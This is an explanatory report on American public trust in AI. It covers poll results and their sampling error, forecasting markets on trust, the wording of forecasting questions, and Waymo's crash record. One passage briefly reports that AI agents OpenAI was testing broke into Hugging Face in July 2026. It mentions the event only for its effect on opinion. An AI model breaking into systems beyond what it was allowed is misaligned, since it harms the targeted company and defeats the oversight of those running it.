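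The gap between use and trust is real, whatever people mean by their answers. At least 30% of Americans had used AI for research without trusting its information most of the time, even assuming that everyone in the trusting 21% had also used it for research. Some of these users may have tried it only once, but the gap also appears among heavy users. In the 2025 poll, 55% of those who used AI tools "very often" said they could trust the information only some of the time or hardly ever.

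### How large a change has to be

Pollsters interview a sample, so two polls can differ even when opinion has stayed the same. If a share *p* of a simple random sample of *n* people gives some answer, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

This is largest when *p* is one half. For 1,397 people it comes to 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,397), or 2.6 percentage points.

Quinnipiac states a margin of error of ±3.3 percentage points for the March 2026 poll, wider than the ±2.6 for a simple random sample of the same size. Some kinds of people answer the phone less than others, so pollsters count some respondents more heavily to match the population. This weighting makes the result less stable. Statisticians call the square of 3.3 / 2.6, about 1.6, the design effect. It means that the 1,397 interviews gave only as much precision as fewer than 900 from a simple random sample.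 A loss of this size is normal, and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline*, which cover two online surveys from 2026, give design effects of 1.68 and 1.67.

A comparison between two polls is subject to the sampling error of both. If each has a margin of 3.3 points, the margin on the difference is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about 4.7 points, and forecasts of the next poll have to allow for that much noise. Quinnipiac's stated margin for April 2025 is ±2.5 points, which seems to leave out the effect of weighting because it is exactly what a simple random sample of 1,562 would give. With the same design effect as in 2026, the margin would be about ±3.1 points, and the smallest clear change between the 2025 and 2026 polls would be about 4.5 points.

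The share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% to 55%, far more than sampling error can explain. Part of the increase probably came from people forming an opinion for the first time rather than turning against AI. The share who gave no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share who expected more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%. Among people with an opinion, the share expecting more harm still rose clearly, from 54% to 62%.

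The one-point drop in trust is also within the margin of error. Margins are narrower for shares far from one half, but a share near 21% still has to change by more than about 3.7 points between these polls to be distinguishable from sampling error. The observed drop is consistent with anything from a fall of nearly five points to a rise of nearly three.

One might expect a rise of about that size even if using AI does make people trust it. In April 2025, 43% of very frequent users trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time, compared with 21% of people who rarely used it and 11% of people who never did. Suppose that over the next year ten in every hundred Americans became very frequent users, six from the "never" group and four from the "rarely" group, and all ten came to trust AI as much as other very frequent users. Overall trust would rise by 6 × 0.32 + 4 × 0.22, or 2.8 points.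 Two polls of this size could easily miss that rise, so trust could look flat even as use grew.

### Information, companies, leaders and society

These polls ask about different things, though pollsters often present all the results as trust in AI. For an annual study with Bentley University, Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share answering "more harm" was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Gallup also asks how much people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In 2026, 27% answered "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 but above the 2023 and 2024 levels. With samples of about a thousand, weighted as heavily as Quinnipiac's, the eight-point rise in "more harm" answers would be a clear change, but the four-point fall in trust in businesses would not.

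In the longest-running series, Pew Research Center asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, when 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. Most of the increase among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years, but the share among adults under 30 has kept rising, from 31% in 2021 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, as Tynes reports.

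| What people rated | Pollster | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's information: can trust it most or almost all of the time | Quinnipiac University | 22% (April 2025) | 21% (March 2026) |
| Businesses: trust them a lot or some to use AI responsibly | Gallup | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| The people leading AI development: do not represent my interests | Quinnipiac University | 37% (April 2025) | 47% (March 2026) |
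| My day-to-day life: AI will do more harm than good | Quinnipiac University | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Society: AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| AI in daily life: more concerned than excited | Pew Research Center | 37% (2021) | 52% (June 2026) |

Americans' views of AI's effects and the people behind it worsened, while their views of its information stayed the same. Their opinions of its skill may have improved. Gallup asked Americans in 2023 and again in 2026 whether AI does various tasks better or worse than people do. The share who thought it worse fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, although Americans still rated AI below people on every task. Someone can consistently think that AI has become both a better driver and a bigger threat to drivers' jobs. In Pew's survey, 71% expected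 AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

Whether Americans call AI good or bad also depends on whether they are asked about society or themselves. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

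A small change in a question's wording can also make opinion appear to shift. In 2025 Quinnipiac asked about "medical advances", and 59% expected AI to do more good than harm. In 2026 it asked about "health care", and the share was 43%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a person can expect AI to discover drugs and still dread dealing with it at a hospital.

Poll questions about the people leading AI development come closest to measuring what Mayer, Davis and Schoorman called benevolence. In 2026, 5% of Americans told Quinnipiac that these people represent their interests, the same as the year before. The share who said they do not rose by ten points, mainly because fewer people said they didn't know enough to judge. This view was most common among people who felt they knew a great deal about AI, at 64%, compared with 29% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. By September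 2026, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 24% had "a lot of" or "some" trust in the leaders of AI companies and 45% had none at all.

Ratings of individual leaders are less informative, since most people don't know who the leaders are. Navigator Research found that 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and 83% with Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic. Yet in a CNBC and Generation Lab survey of 1,088 people aged 18 to 34, about 76% said they did not trust Amodei to act responsibly on AI, according to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names*. Young adults may know him better than older adults do, but hardly enough to explain the difference. The survey's figures for Microsoft's Satya Nadella, 35% trusting and 65% distrusting, add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not say they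 had no view. Many were probably expressing distrust of technology executives in general.

Voters also separate a company's products from its conduct with AI. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), published by a consultancy, reports a May 2026 poll in which 54% named Google as the company they trusted most for online search. Google also ranked first for developing AI responsibly, but only 10% named it, and 59% named none of the eight companies or were unsure. Jacovi and Miller would expect this, since good search results are not evidence of responsible AI development.

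### Before and after the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and in September several AI leaders called for slower development. Quinnipiac asked before and after these events whether AI would do more harm or good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm was 55% in March and 53% in September, and the share expecting more good was 34% both times. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the September sample as 1,202 adults, interviewed from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of ±3.5 points. The margin on the difference in the harm share is then about 4.8 points, so the true change was probably between a fall of seven points and a rise of three, and a large turn against AI on this question is very unlikely.

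But the question is poorly suited to measuring how the events in July affected opinion. A break-in at a technology company has little effect on most people's day-to-day lives, and someone could become much more afraid of autonomous agents without changing her answer. Other polls asked about such fears more directly, but only after the events. In the ABC News poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. In September, Quinnipiac found that 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents harming humanity, while 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do so. There are no earlier readings to compare these figures with, so they don't show how the events affected opinion.

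Similar questions cannot supply the missing readings, because they measure different opinions. In March, 74% told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and in September, 86% wanted AI companies to have to meet independent safety standards. The same people could have held both views all year, so the higher figure does not show that support for regulation grew. In March, 51% also said AI was developing faster than they had expected. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought it was developing too fast. These two figures do not show a trend either, because a person can be surprised by the speed and still welcome it.

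In Navigator Research's September poll, 42% of Americans had a favourable view of AI and 51% an unfavourable one, but in the first days of October the figures were 46% and 45%. If the summer's news had turned people against AI, some had changed their minds again within weeks. The changes were larger within some groups. Among Republicans, the favourable share minus the unfavourable share was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September and +15 in October. Among men aged 55 and over, the figures for the same months were +10, −10 and +12.

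The warnings may have alarmed these groups in September, and President Trump's friendly meeting with AI executives later that month may have reassured them. Alternatively, Navigator's September sample may have been unusually gloomy by chance. Subgroups are small, and subtracting one share from the other makes swings look bigger because a person who switches from favourable to unfavourable counts twice. Either way, these groups' views were almost exactly the same in October as in December, which agrees with Quinnipiac's result.

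Pew's next survey may provide a better test because it will have a recent baseline. Pew last asked its concerned-or-excited question from 22 to 28 June 2026, about two weeks before the break-in. Its reports can appear months after the interviews, however. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) came out at the end of October but uses the same June interviews, so it can't show any reaction to what happened later that summer.

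### Why people use what they do not trust

The simplest explanation of the gap between use and trust is that people use AI where mistakes do little harm, or where they can check its answers. This would be reasonable under the rule for when checking is worthwhile. The activities in Quinnipiac's 2026 poll mostly fit this explanation. While 51% had used AI to research topics they were curious about, 20% had used it for medical advice and 15% for personal advice. Yam and colleagues found similar caution about AI in health care. Americans were generally open to AI handling medical tasks if a human reviewed the work, but 60% were uncomfortable with its use for things like diagnosis and treatment. Quinnipiac's respondents overwhelmingly wanted a human involved in reading medical scans, even if AI had proved more accurate.

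There is less evidence that people do the checking themselves, and the Melbourne survey found that many employees had skipped it. People may also overrate their ability to spot a problem. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 76% of the youngest adults were confident they could tell a real video from an AI fake, but 38% had shared a video they later learned was AI-generated. Among the oldest respondents, 21% were confident and 12% had shared such a video. Confidence does not guarantee a good check, but these figures don't show that it makes people careless, since younger people presumably share more videos and are more likely to learn of their mistakes.

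Lack of choice explains little of the recent growth in AI use. Some workers must have no choice, since 32% of American workers told Quinnipiac that they used AI in their jobs. But use for school or work projects rose only from 24% to 27%, within sampling error, while use to satisfy curiosity rose by 14 points. Navigator Research found that 92% of users had personal reasons for using AI. Richer people, who can usually refuse a tool more easily, also use it more. In households with incomes above $200,000, 72% had used AI for research, compared with 42% in those below $50,000. A milder lack of choice is harder to rule out, because search engines now show AI-written answers to people who never asked for them.

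Stated distrust may also have little influence on what people do. Navigator Research found that 35% of people with an unfavourable view of AI use it anyway. This is weak evidence, since they may dislike AI's effect on jobs or the internet and still find its answers useful. Quinnipiac's 2026 poll offers a better example because its question was about the information itself. Among the youngest adults, 63% had used AI for research, but only 26% thought they could trust its information at least most of the time.

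Yet people who use AI more also tend to trust it more. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, only 7% of very frequent users said they could hardly ever trust AI's information, compared with 42% of people who never used it. Most heavy users report partial trust, which is compatible with either careful or careless use.

The gap between use and trust probably exists more because AI's mistakes often do little harm than because people have to use it, since use has grown most where people choose it and little is at stake. It is much less certain whether people's wariness also leads them to check the answers that matter. Pollsters could learn more by asking users when they last checked an AI answer and what they found, which Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll did not ask.

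## Forecasting questions about public trust in AI

Polls measure opinion at the time they are taken, so finding out now what people will think in 2030 requires a forecast. Several websites collect such forecasts, and the question closest to trust comes from Nicholas Carlini, who researches the security of AI systems. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, complained that people with confident opinions about AI tend to make claims too vague to refute, such as "AIs can never reason." By contrast, a single match could have refuted the claim that AI will never beat a human at Go. He gave his readers about 30 questions, asked for a probability or a 90% range on each, and offered to remind them of their answers every January until 2030.

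One question is how likely it is that people will regularly ask AI systems for answers or plans, and will believe even an answer that seems unreasonable because they assume the system "knows best". A user of the forecasting site Manifold copied it there as a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out depending on an event and readers take the price as a probability. In the market, *Will people regularly trust AI systems to "know best"*, the price for this happening by 1 January 2030 was 80% in April 2026, up from 73% in July 2025.

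There is little reason to trust the estimate of an 80% chance that people will defer to AI within four years, because hardly anybody traded on the question and nobody has said clearly what would count as a yes.

### How a few bets make a price

Manifold's users trade with play money called mana (Ṁ). A YES contract pays Ṁ1 if the event happens, and a NO contract pays Ṁ1 if it does not. Someone who thinks the event has a 90% chance of happening expects to profit from buying YES at any price below Ṁ0.90. Buying YES raises its price, and people who disagree lower it by buying NO. The price settles when nobody thinks another trade is worth making.

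Traders in a small market may find nobody to trade with, so Manifold provides a pool of contracts they can trade against at a price set by formula. In the simplest version, the pool holds *y* YES contracts and *n* NO contracts, the price of YES is *n* / (*y* + *n*), and every trade leaves *y* × *n* unchanged. Suppose a pool starts with 25 of each, for a price of 50%, and one person spends Ṁ25 on YES. Her money adds 25 new contracts of each kind to the pool, which then holds 50 of each. She takes out YES contracts until 12.5 remain, because 12.5 × 50 = 25 × 25. The price is now 50 / 62.5, or 80%, so a single bet of Ṁ25 has moved it to the same figure as the headline forecast.

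The market's own record fits this arithmetic well. It has five options, one for each New Year's Day from 2026 to 2030.

| Will it happen by | July 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | 28% | 22% |
| 1 January 2027 | 51% | 34% |
| 1 January 2028 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 January 2029 | 67% | 67% |
| 1 January 2030 | 73% | 80% |

If each option had a pool of Ṁ25, the three changes in the table would have taken about Ṁ26 of bets. Between the two dates, the total traded rose by Ṁ27, from Ṁ78 to Ṁ105, and the number of traders apparently rose from three to five. The changes also look like a few isolated bets. Somebody who had learned that people were deferring to AI more slowly than expected would have lowered the 2028 price along with the 2027 price, but the 2028 price did not move.

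New Manifold users start with Ṁ1,000, more than nine times the total traded on this question. By the same formula, spending Ṁ100 on NO would lower the price for 2030 from 80% to below 5%. Traders had little reason to move the price, even if they thought it was wrong. A trader who believes the true chance is 90% can expect to gain 12.5% by buying at 80%, but she has to wait nearly four years for it, and many other markets pay out next month.

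A price carries information to the extent that people who know something have bet on it, and here the total bet was about Ṁ100, though a handful of traders can still be right. Asterisk (2026), a magazine, published an analysis of several thousand markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet real money. Among markets that ran for at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, but the analysis found no clear relationship for shorter ones. The author, who runs a company that sells AI forecasts, could not compare these sites with Manifold because too few of their questions overlapped. If the result also holds for play money, it is a reason to trust Carlini's market less, because that market runs for years with almost no trading.

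### Settling a question on "vibes"

Every forecasting question needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding which answer was right. The creator of one prediction market on trust in AI promised to go "mostly on 'vibes'". The market resolves yes if people treat AI systems as "mostly infallible oracles" and no if they are generally suspicious of AI's output. Most plausible outcomes fall between these two, and the criteria do not cover them. The only test given is an example in which an AI system and Wikipedia disagree about a fact, and people "overwhelmingly" believe one or the other.

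One trader asked what percentage of people the question required, and another pointed out that the answer depends on who is sampled to represent "people". A third thought it was already happening, because coworkers who were otherwise smart repeated what GPT had told them without checking it. That would satisfy a loose reading of the question but not a strict one, since most of what GPT tells an office worker probably seems quite reasonable.

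So the price combines a forecast about people with a forecast about the judge. Suppose a trader thinks there is an 80% chance that the judge will read the question loosely, in which case yes is 95% likely, and a 20% chance of a strict reading, in which case yes is only 20% likely. She should pay

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80

An 80% price is therefore compatible with a belief that people will probably not accept unreasonable answers from AI. The option for 1 January 2026 gives direct evidence of this. It was still open at 22% in April 2026, more than three months after that date, although what people had done by the deadline was already settled. The remaining uncertainty was about how the option would be resolved, or whether anyone would resolve it.

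Even a clear yes would not show whether the trust was warranted. The market's description compares AI with Google Maps and the chess program Stockfish. Drivers accept odd-looking detours from Google Maps because they assume there is traffic ahead, and grandmasters accept strange moves from Stockfish because it plays better than they do. In both cases, people sensibly defer to a system with an excellent record. But the market would also resolve yes if people believed a fluent chatbot over Wikipedia for no good reason.

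### Questions tied to polls

A forecaster can avoid relying on a judge's subjective impression by asking what a particular poll will find. Manifold's *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?* uses Gallup's annual question about whether AI does more good or more harm. The share answering "more good" was 13% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. In December 2025, the market's probability that the share would rise above its 2024 level was 33%.

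Even this rule contains a mistake. It requires a higher share than in 2024, "i.e. 13% or higher", but 13% would only equal the 2024 share. The mistake made no difference because Gallup reported 9%, so the answer was clearly no.

That result does not make 33% a bad forecast, since an event with a 33% chance fails to happen about two times in three. But the price may reflect little insight into public opinion, because the threshold was only one point above the last result and sampling error alone could account for it. If the true share had stayed at exactly 12%, a poll of 1,000 people with the usual loss of precision from weighting would still have shown 13% or more about 35% of the time, and a poll of 3,000 about 25% of the time.

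A larger market, Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, had 63 traders and about Ṁ18,000 traded by April 2026. Traders forecast the share of Americans who think AI's benefits for society outweigh its drawbacks, minus the share who think the opposite, in YouGov's last poll of 2026. A poll question about positive or negative effects on society also counts, as does any other wording that the judge, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, considers comparable. If YouGov publishes no comparable poll in the second half of the year, the market's question has no answer.

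This rule is much better than the one in Carlini's market, but the choice of wording can still decide the result. Traders started from a figure of −11, from YouGov (2025). Two later YouGov polls, taken a few weeks apart, gave very different figures (YouGov, 2026).

| Date of YouGov's poll | Answers counted as favourable | Favourable | Unfavourable | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Benefits "greatly" or "somewhat" outweigh drawbacks | 25% | 36% | −11 |
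| 6 to 9 March 2026 | Effects "entirely" or "mostly" positive | 16% | 47% | −31 |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | Effects "very" or "somewhat" positive | 31% | 46% | −15 |

The unfavourable share hardly differs between the two 2026 polls, but the favourable share doubles. Presumably people who expect AI to do somewhat more good than harm will choose "somewhat positive" but not "mostly positive". In the early March poll, which YouGov conducted for *The Economist*, 27% chose a middle answer, that the effects would be equally positive and negative. In the later poll, 17% chose "neither". If the last poll of 2026 uses the *Economist* answer options, Lifland will have to decide whether they are comparable, which could move the result by two of the market's ten-point brackets.

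Sampling error is large compared with the brackets too. When *a* is the favourable share, *b* the unfavourable share, *n* the sample size and *D* the design effect from weighting, the margin of error on the net figure is

1.96 × √(*D* × (*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²) / *n*)

The margin of error is roughly ±6 points for YouGov's August 2025 poll, which had 1,128 people and a design effect of about 1.7, and close to ±7 for the poll that ended on 2 April. A true figure of −15 could easily produce a result anywhere from −22 to −8, which overlaps three brackets.

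The traders' prices were spread about as widely as this would justify, with 23% on −30 to −20, 27% on −20 to −10 and 25% on −10 to 0. They also put 15% on a net figure of zero or above, which seems too high given that all three polls were clearly negative. Manifold's prices in March had all been within a point of these, although the two polls in the table were published between the two dates. Either the traders thought the polls cancelled out, or few of them were paying attention.

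Later polls give no reason to expect a positive result. In September, Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% called AI's impact on society negative and 11% called it positive, a net of −28, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll*. The October poll for ABC News, which offered no middle answer, found a net of −15. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes growing worry in September. YouGov asked Americans its question about AI's effects on society again on 5 November, in *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026). That poll should resolve the market unless YouGov publishes another one before the end of December.

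Forecasters did reasonably well on one question of this kind. *In the 2021 AIMS survey, what percentage of US adults agreed with...* was a Metaculus question about the statement "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people," from a survey of attitudes to artificial minds. The combined forecast of 31 people was 65.6%, and the result was 69.2%, a difference about the size of a poll's sampling error. But the middle half of the forecast ran from 53% to 78%, and one result inside a range that wide is weak evidence of skill. The statement is also only loosely related to trust. The word "may" makes it easy to accept, and someone who trusts a chatbot can still agree that robots may harm future generations.

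### Who the forecasters are

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict how AI would develop that year. One question was based on a Gallup poll that regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. About 0.4% had recently named computers or technological advancement, and the median forecast was that this would rise to 2% by the end of 2025. It rose to about 0.6%, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that analysed the results.

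The error was small in percentage points. In a sample of 1,000, the median forecast was equivalent to 20 people and the actual result to 6. But it was a poor forecast of change, because the median forecaster expected the share to grow four- or fivefold and it grew by about half. Some forecasters predicted more than 5% because they expected job losses and worries about AI safety to catch the public's attention.

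The forecasters were not typical of the public whose opinion they were predicting. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its posts on X and its newsletter. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience with AI, though mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. People with these beliefs have good reason to think AI is the country's most important problem, and may expect others to agree soon. Epoch AI's writer similarly suggests that technologists overrate the importance of their technology, but adds that many respondents may have just picked a round number.

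Having 421 forecasters does not solve this. Each forecaster's error has an individual part and a part shared by the whole group. Averaging 421 forecasts shrinks the typical size of the individual part about twentyfold (√421 is 20.5) but does not reduce the shared part. If everybody reads the same newsletter, the shared part may be most of the error.

The same people predicted the technology itself well, with median forecasts that were almost exactly right for two difficult tests of AI, one in machine-learning research and one in mathematics. They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies, forecasting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. A general tendency to exaggerate AI is therefore unlikely to explain why they overestimated its place among the public's worries. One question about opinion in one year is also too little evidence to show that they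 habitually make this error. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that its own staff did better than most on public concern, although they too expect AI to advance fast.

Play-money traders also priced the same statistic badly. In December 2025 Manifold listed a 12% chance that at least 2% of Americans would name technology as the top problem before the end of the year, and an 11% chance that at least 5% would. These prices imply that if the share reached 2%, it had a 92% chance of reaching 5% as well. Traders can't have believed this, since the share was well under 1% at the time. Such prices persist because traders earn only a few mana, Manifold's play money, for correcting them.

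Carlini's readers had a different fault, overconfidence. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) looked at ranges that they were supposed to be 90% sure of. Forecasters are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so nine in ten of these ranges should have contained the answer. But on one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible result fell inside more than half of them, and Carlini could tell years in advance that the forecasts were miscalibrated. He found the same overconfidence across his questions, which is a reason to discount any confident figure for 2030 from a similar crowd, including 80%.

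### Why no event settles a "should"

All these questions are about what people will believe or say. None is about whether people should trust AI, which a forecasting site cannot settle by waiting to see what happens.

Suppose everyone agrees in 2030 that an assistant gets 2% of legal questions wrong, and that a lawyer charges $100 for a check that catches 80% of the errors. The check is worth buying if an error costs more than $100 / (0.8 × 0.02), or $6,250. A tenant who uses the assistant to fight an eviction still has to decide how bad it would be to lose her home, which an audit can't measure. When a landlord relies on the assistant and the tenant bears the risk, two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the landlord's trust is acceptable.

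Facts can reduce this disagreement considerably. Few people argue about whether to trust a pocket calculator, because it errs so rarely that they would trust it under almost any view of the stakes. If AI systems became that reliable at some task, people would have little reason to debate whether they should trust AI with it. Until then, a forecasting site needs a proxy for the answer.

One option is to ask forecasters what share of a named expert panel will say, in December 2030, that people are right to rely on AI for medical advice. The panel would know much more than anybody does now, and its vote would resolve the question on a set date. But forecasters would be predicting the panel's opinions, including its mistakes. The choice of members would strongly affect the result, and experts who relied on AI for medical advice themselves might be slow to see a problem with it.

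A forecasting site could also reward people for predicting each other. Each person answers the "should" question, and the site pays those who come closest to what the rest of the group says. Nobody has to wait until 2030, and forecasters who have studied the matter separately can naturally converge on the truth, but they can also converge on a popular error. For example, a doctor who has repeatedly seen a chatbot give wrong doses in Vietnamese, and who knows that the other forecasters use it only in English, will earn more by leaving that evidence out of her answer.

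The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has used a question that mixes the two ideas. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys more than 300 experts, along with 60 people with outstanding forecasting records and 1,400 members of the public. The question, asked in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. FRI asked respondents to predict what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

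FRI first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. Critics pointed out that the experts had forecast shares of a vote, not probabilities. One expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, while another thinks there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average vote of 23%, but the first is sure that the rapid scenario will lose, and the second gives it a 23% chance of winning. Similarly, an election candidate with a forecast vote share of 55% has about a 95% chance of winning if the forecast's typical error is three points, and about a 69% chance if it is ten.

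One of the report's authors defended the original reading, arguing that the panel's judgement was a proxy for the truth. This argument has some merit, because the average forecast share equals the probability that a randomly chosen panellist will choose the scenario. But most readers would have taken it as a probability about AI, not about a panellist's answer. FRI accepted the criticism, and by December 2025 it had rewritten the sentence to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

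The wording was easy to correct, but disagreement about what the scenarios meant is harder to resolve. Some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived, while one critic thought it was close to human-level AI. If experts cannot agree on whether a written description fits the AI of 2025, a panel in 2030 will find it at least as hard to agree on whether AI deserves trust, and the result may depend on how each member understands "trust".

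### Five questions in place of one

The remaining substitute is to choose measurable conditions. "Humans should trust AI by 2030" does not specify which humans, which AI, or what they would trust it to do. The table shows one way to replace it with answerable questions, all due to resolve by 31 December 2029.

| Task | Question and threshold | Source | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving information | Do at least 30% of US adults say they can trust AI's information most or almost all of the time? | Quinnipiac University Poll, last survey of 2029 to ask | Whether the information deserves it |
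| Answering health questions | Does each of the three most used chatbots get at least 95% right? | A public health agency's test on 1,000 unpublished questions from real users | How much harm the wrong answers do |
| Helping people decide | Do people accept its right answers at least 50 percentage points more often than its wrong ones? | A peer-reviewed experiment with at least 2,000 adults | How people behave when they have more at stake than in a study |
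| Keeping a steady standard | If researchers secretly make an assistant 30 points less accurate, do users lower their estimate of its accuracy by at least 15 points within a month? | A peer-reviewed experiment with at least 2,000 adults | Whether the estimate was right to begin with |
| Driving passengers | Do driverless taxis injure at most half as many people per mile as human drivers in the same cities? | California regulators' crash and mileage records for 2028 | Who answers for the injuries that remain |

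The first question measures only how much people trust AI. The tests of chatbots and taxis measure trustworthiness, not whether people's trust follows it. The experiment with a secretly weakened assistant comes closest to measuring warranted trust as Jacovi and colleagues define it. Ruth, who reads the monthly audit, would pass it, but Tom, who goes by the assistant's tone, would not. The pessimist who always subtracts twenty points would also pass, so the table needs the question about accepting right and wrong answers too.

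Each threshold involves a judgement, but stating it as a number at least lets people see and dispute it. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) put the first question's share at 21%, so reaching 30% would take a rise well beyond sampling error. Using a different poll could change the answer. In February 2026, 35% told YouGov (2026) that they trusted AI at least a fair amount, and in the poll that ended on 2 April, 47% said they trusted it that much to provide accurate information. The 95% threshold for chatbots is even more plainly a value judgement, because it treats one wrong answer in twenty as acceptable, and someone thinking of wrong drug doses may disagree.

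Combining the answers also requires judging how closely they are related and how many yeses are enough. If each of the five questions has a 60% chance of a yes and the answers are independent, the chance of five yeses is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the answers all depend on the same thing, such as how good the models become, the chance could be as high as 60%. Someone who requires all five will usually be more pessimistic about 2030 than someone who requires only three, even if they agree on the probability of each yes.

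The sources for these questions could also fail. AI Digest's 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerous its models' persuasive abilities were, but OpenAI dropped the category that April and the question was never resolved. A published test can also become unreliable because companies train their models to do well on it. Some of AI Digest's forecasters expected fast progress on a programming test for this reason. The health questions in the table therefore have to stay unpublished, and a public agency would be a better source than a chatbot's maker.

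Forecasts on the five questions would also differ in quality. Quinnipiac has two earlier readings to start from, and regulators already collect crash reports. The two experiments on how people respond to right, wrong and worsening answers have no regular series of past results, so a forecaster would have to guess the present value before predicting a future one. The 2025 forecasters did worse on AI's effects in the world than on its test scores, and Epoch AI thinks a lack of good data was part of the reason. Data on warranted trust are even scarcer, and somebody would have to fund a first round of experiments before forecasts of later rounds were worth much.

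## Driverless taxis and the miles needed to show they are safe

Driverless taxis are easier to judge than most AI systems because they do one job, American operators must report their crashes, and they can be compared with human drivers. Passengers, pedestrians and other drivers all rely on the cars not to hurt them, although only the passengers agreed to. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is by far the largest operator and has offered the public driverless rides since 2020.

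### Waymo's crash record

On its safety page, Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the same areas have 3.77, which makes its rate 82% lower. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

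| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
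| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's counts but treat the human rate as exactly known, so they are a little too narrow.

The method comes from Kusano and colleagues, who are researchers at Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026; ADS means automated driving system) summarises their two peer-reviewed papers. The 2024 paper found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction at intersections. The overall estimate has hardly changed while the mileage has grown 38-fold.

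To build the human benchmark, the researchers took police-reported crashes and total miles driven from public records for the same counties. They kept only passenger vehicles, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They counted vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two human-driven cars, while a collision with a Waymo usually involves only one Waymo. They also raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report to the police. Without this last correction, the human rate would be 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

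The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, checked the comparison by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (roughly 60% to 76%, allowing only for sampling error). Their judgements were subjective, but they would have to have wrongly excluded about 140 crashes for the two rates to be equal.

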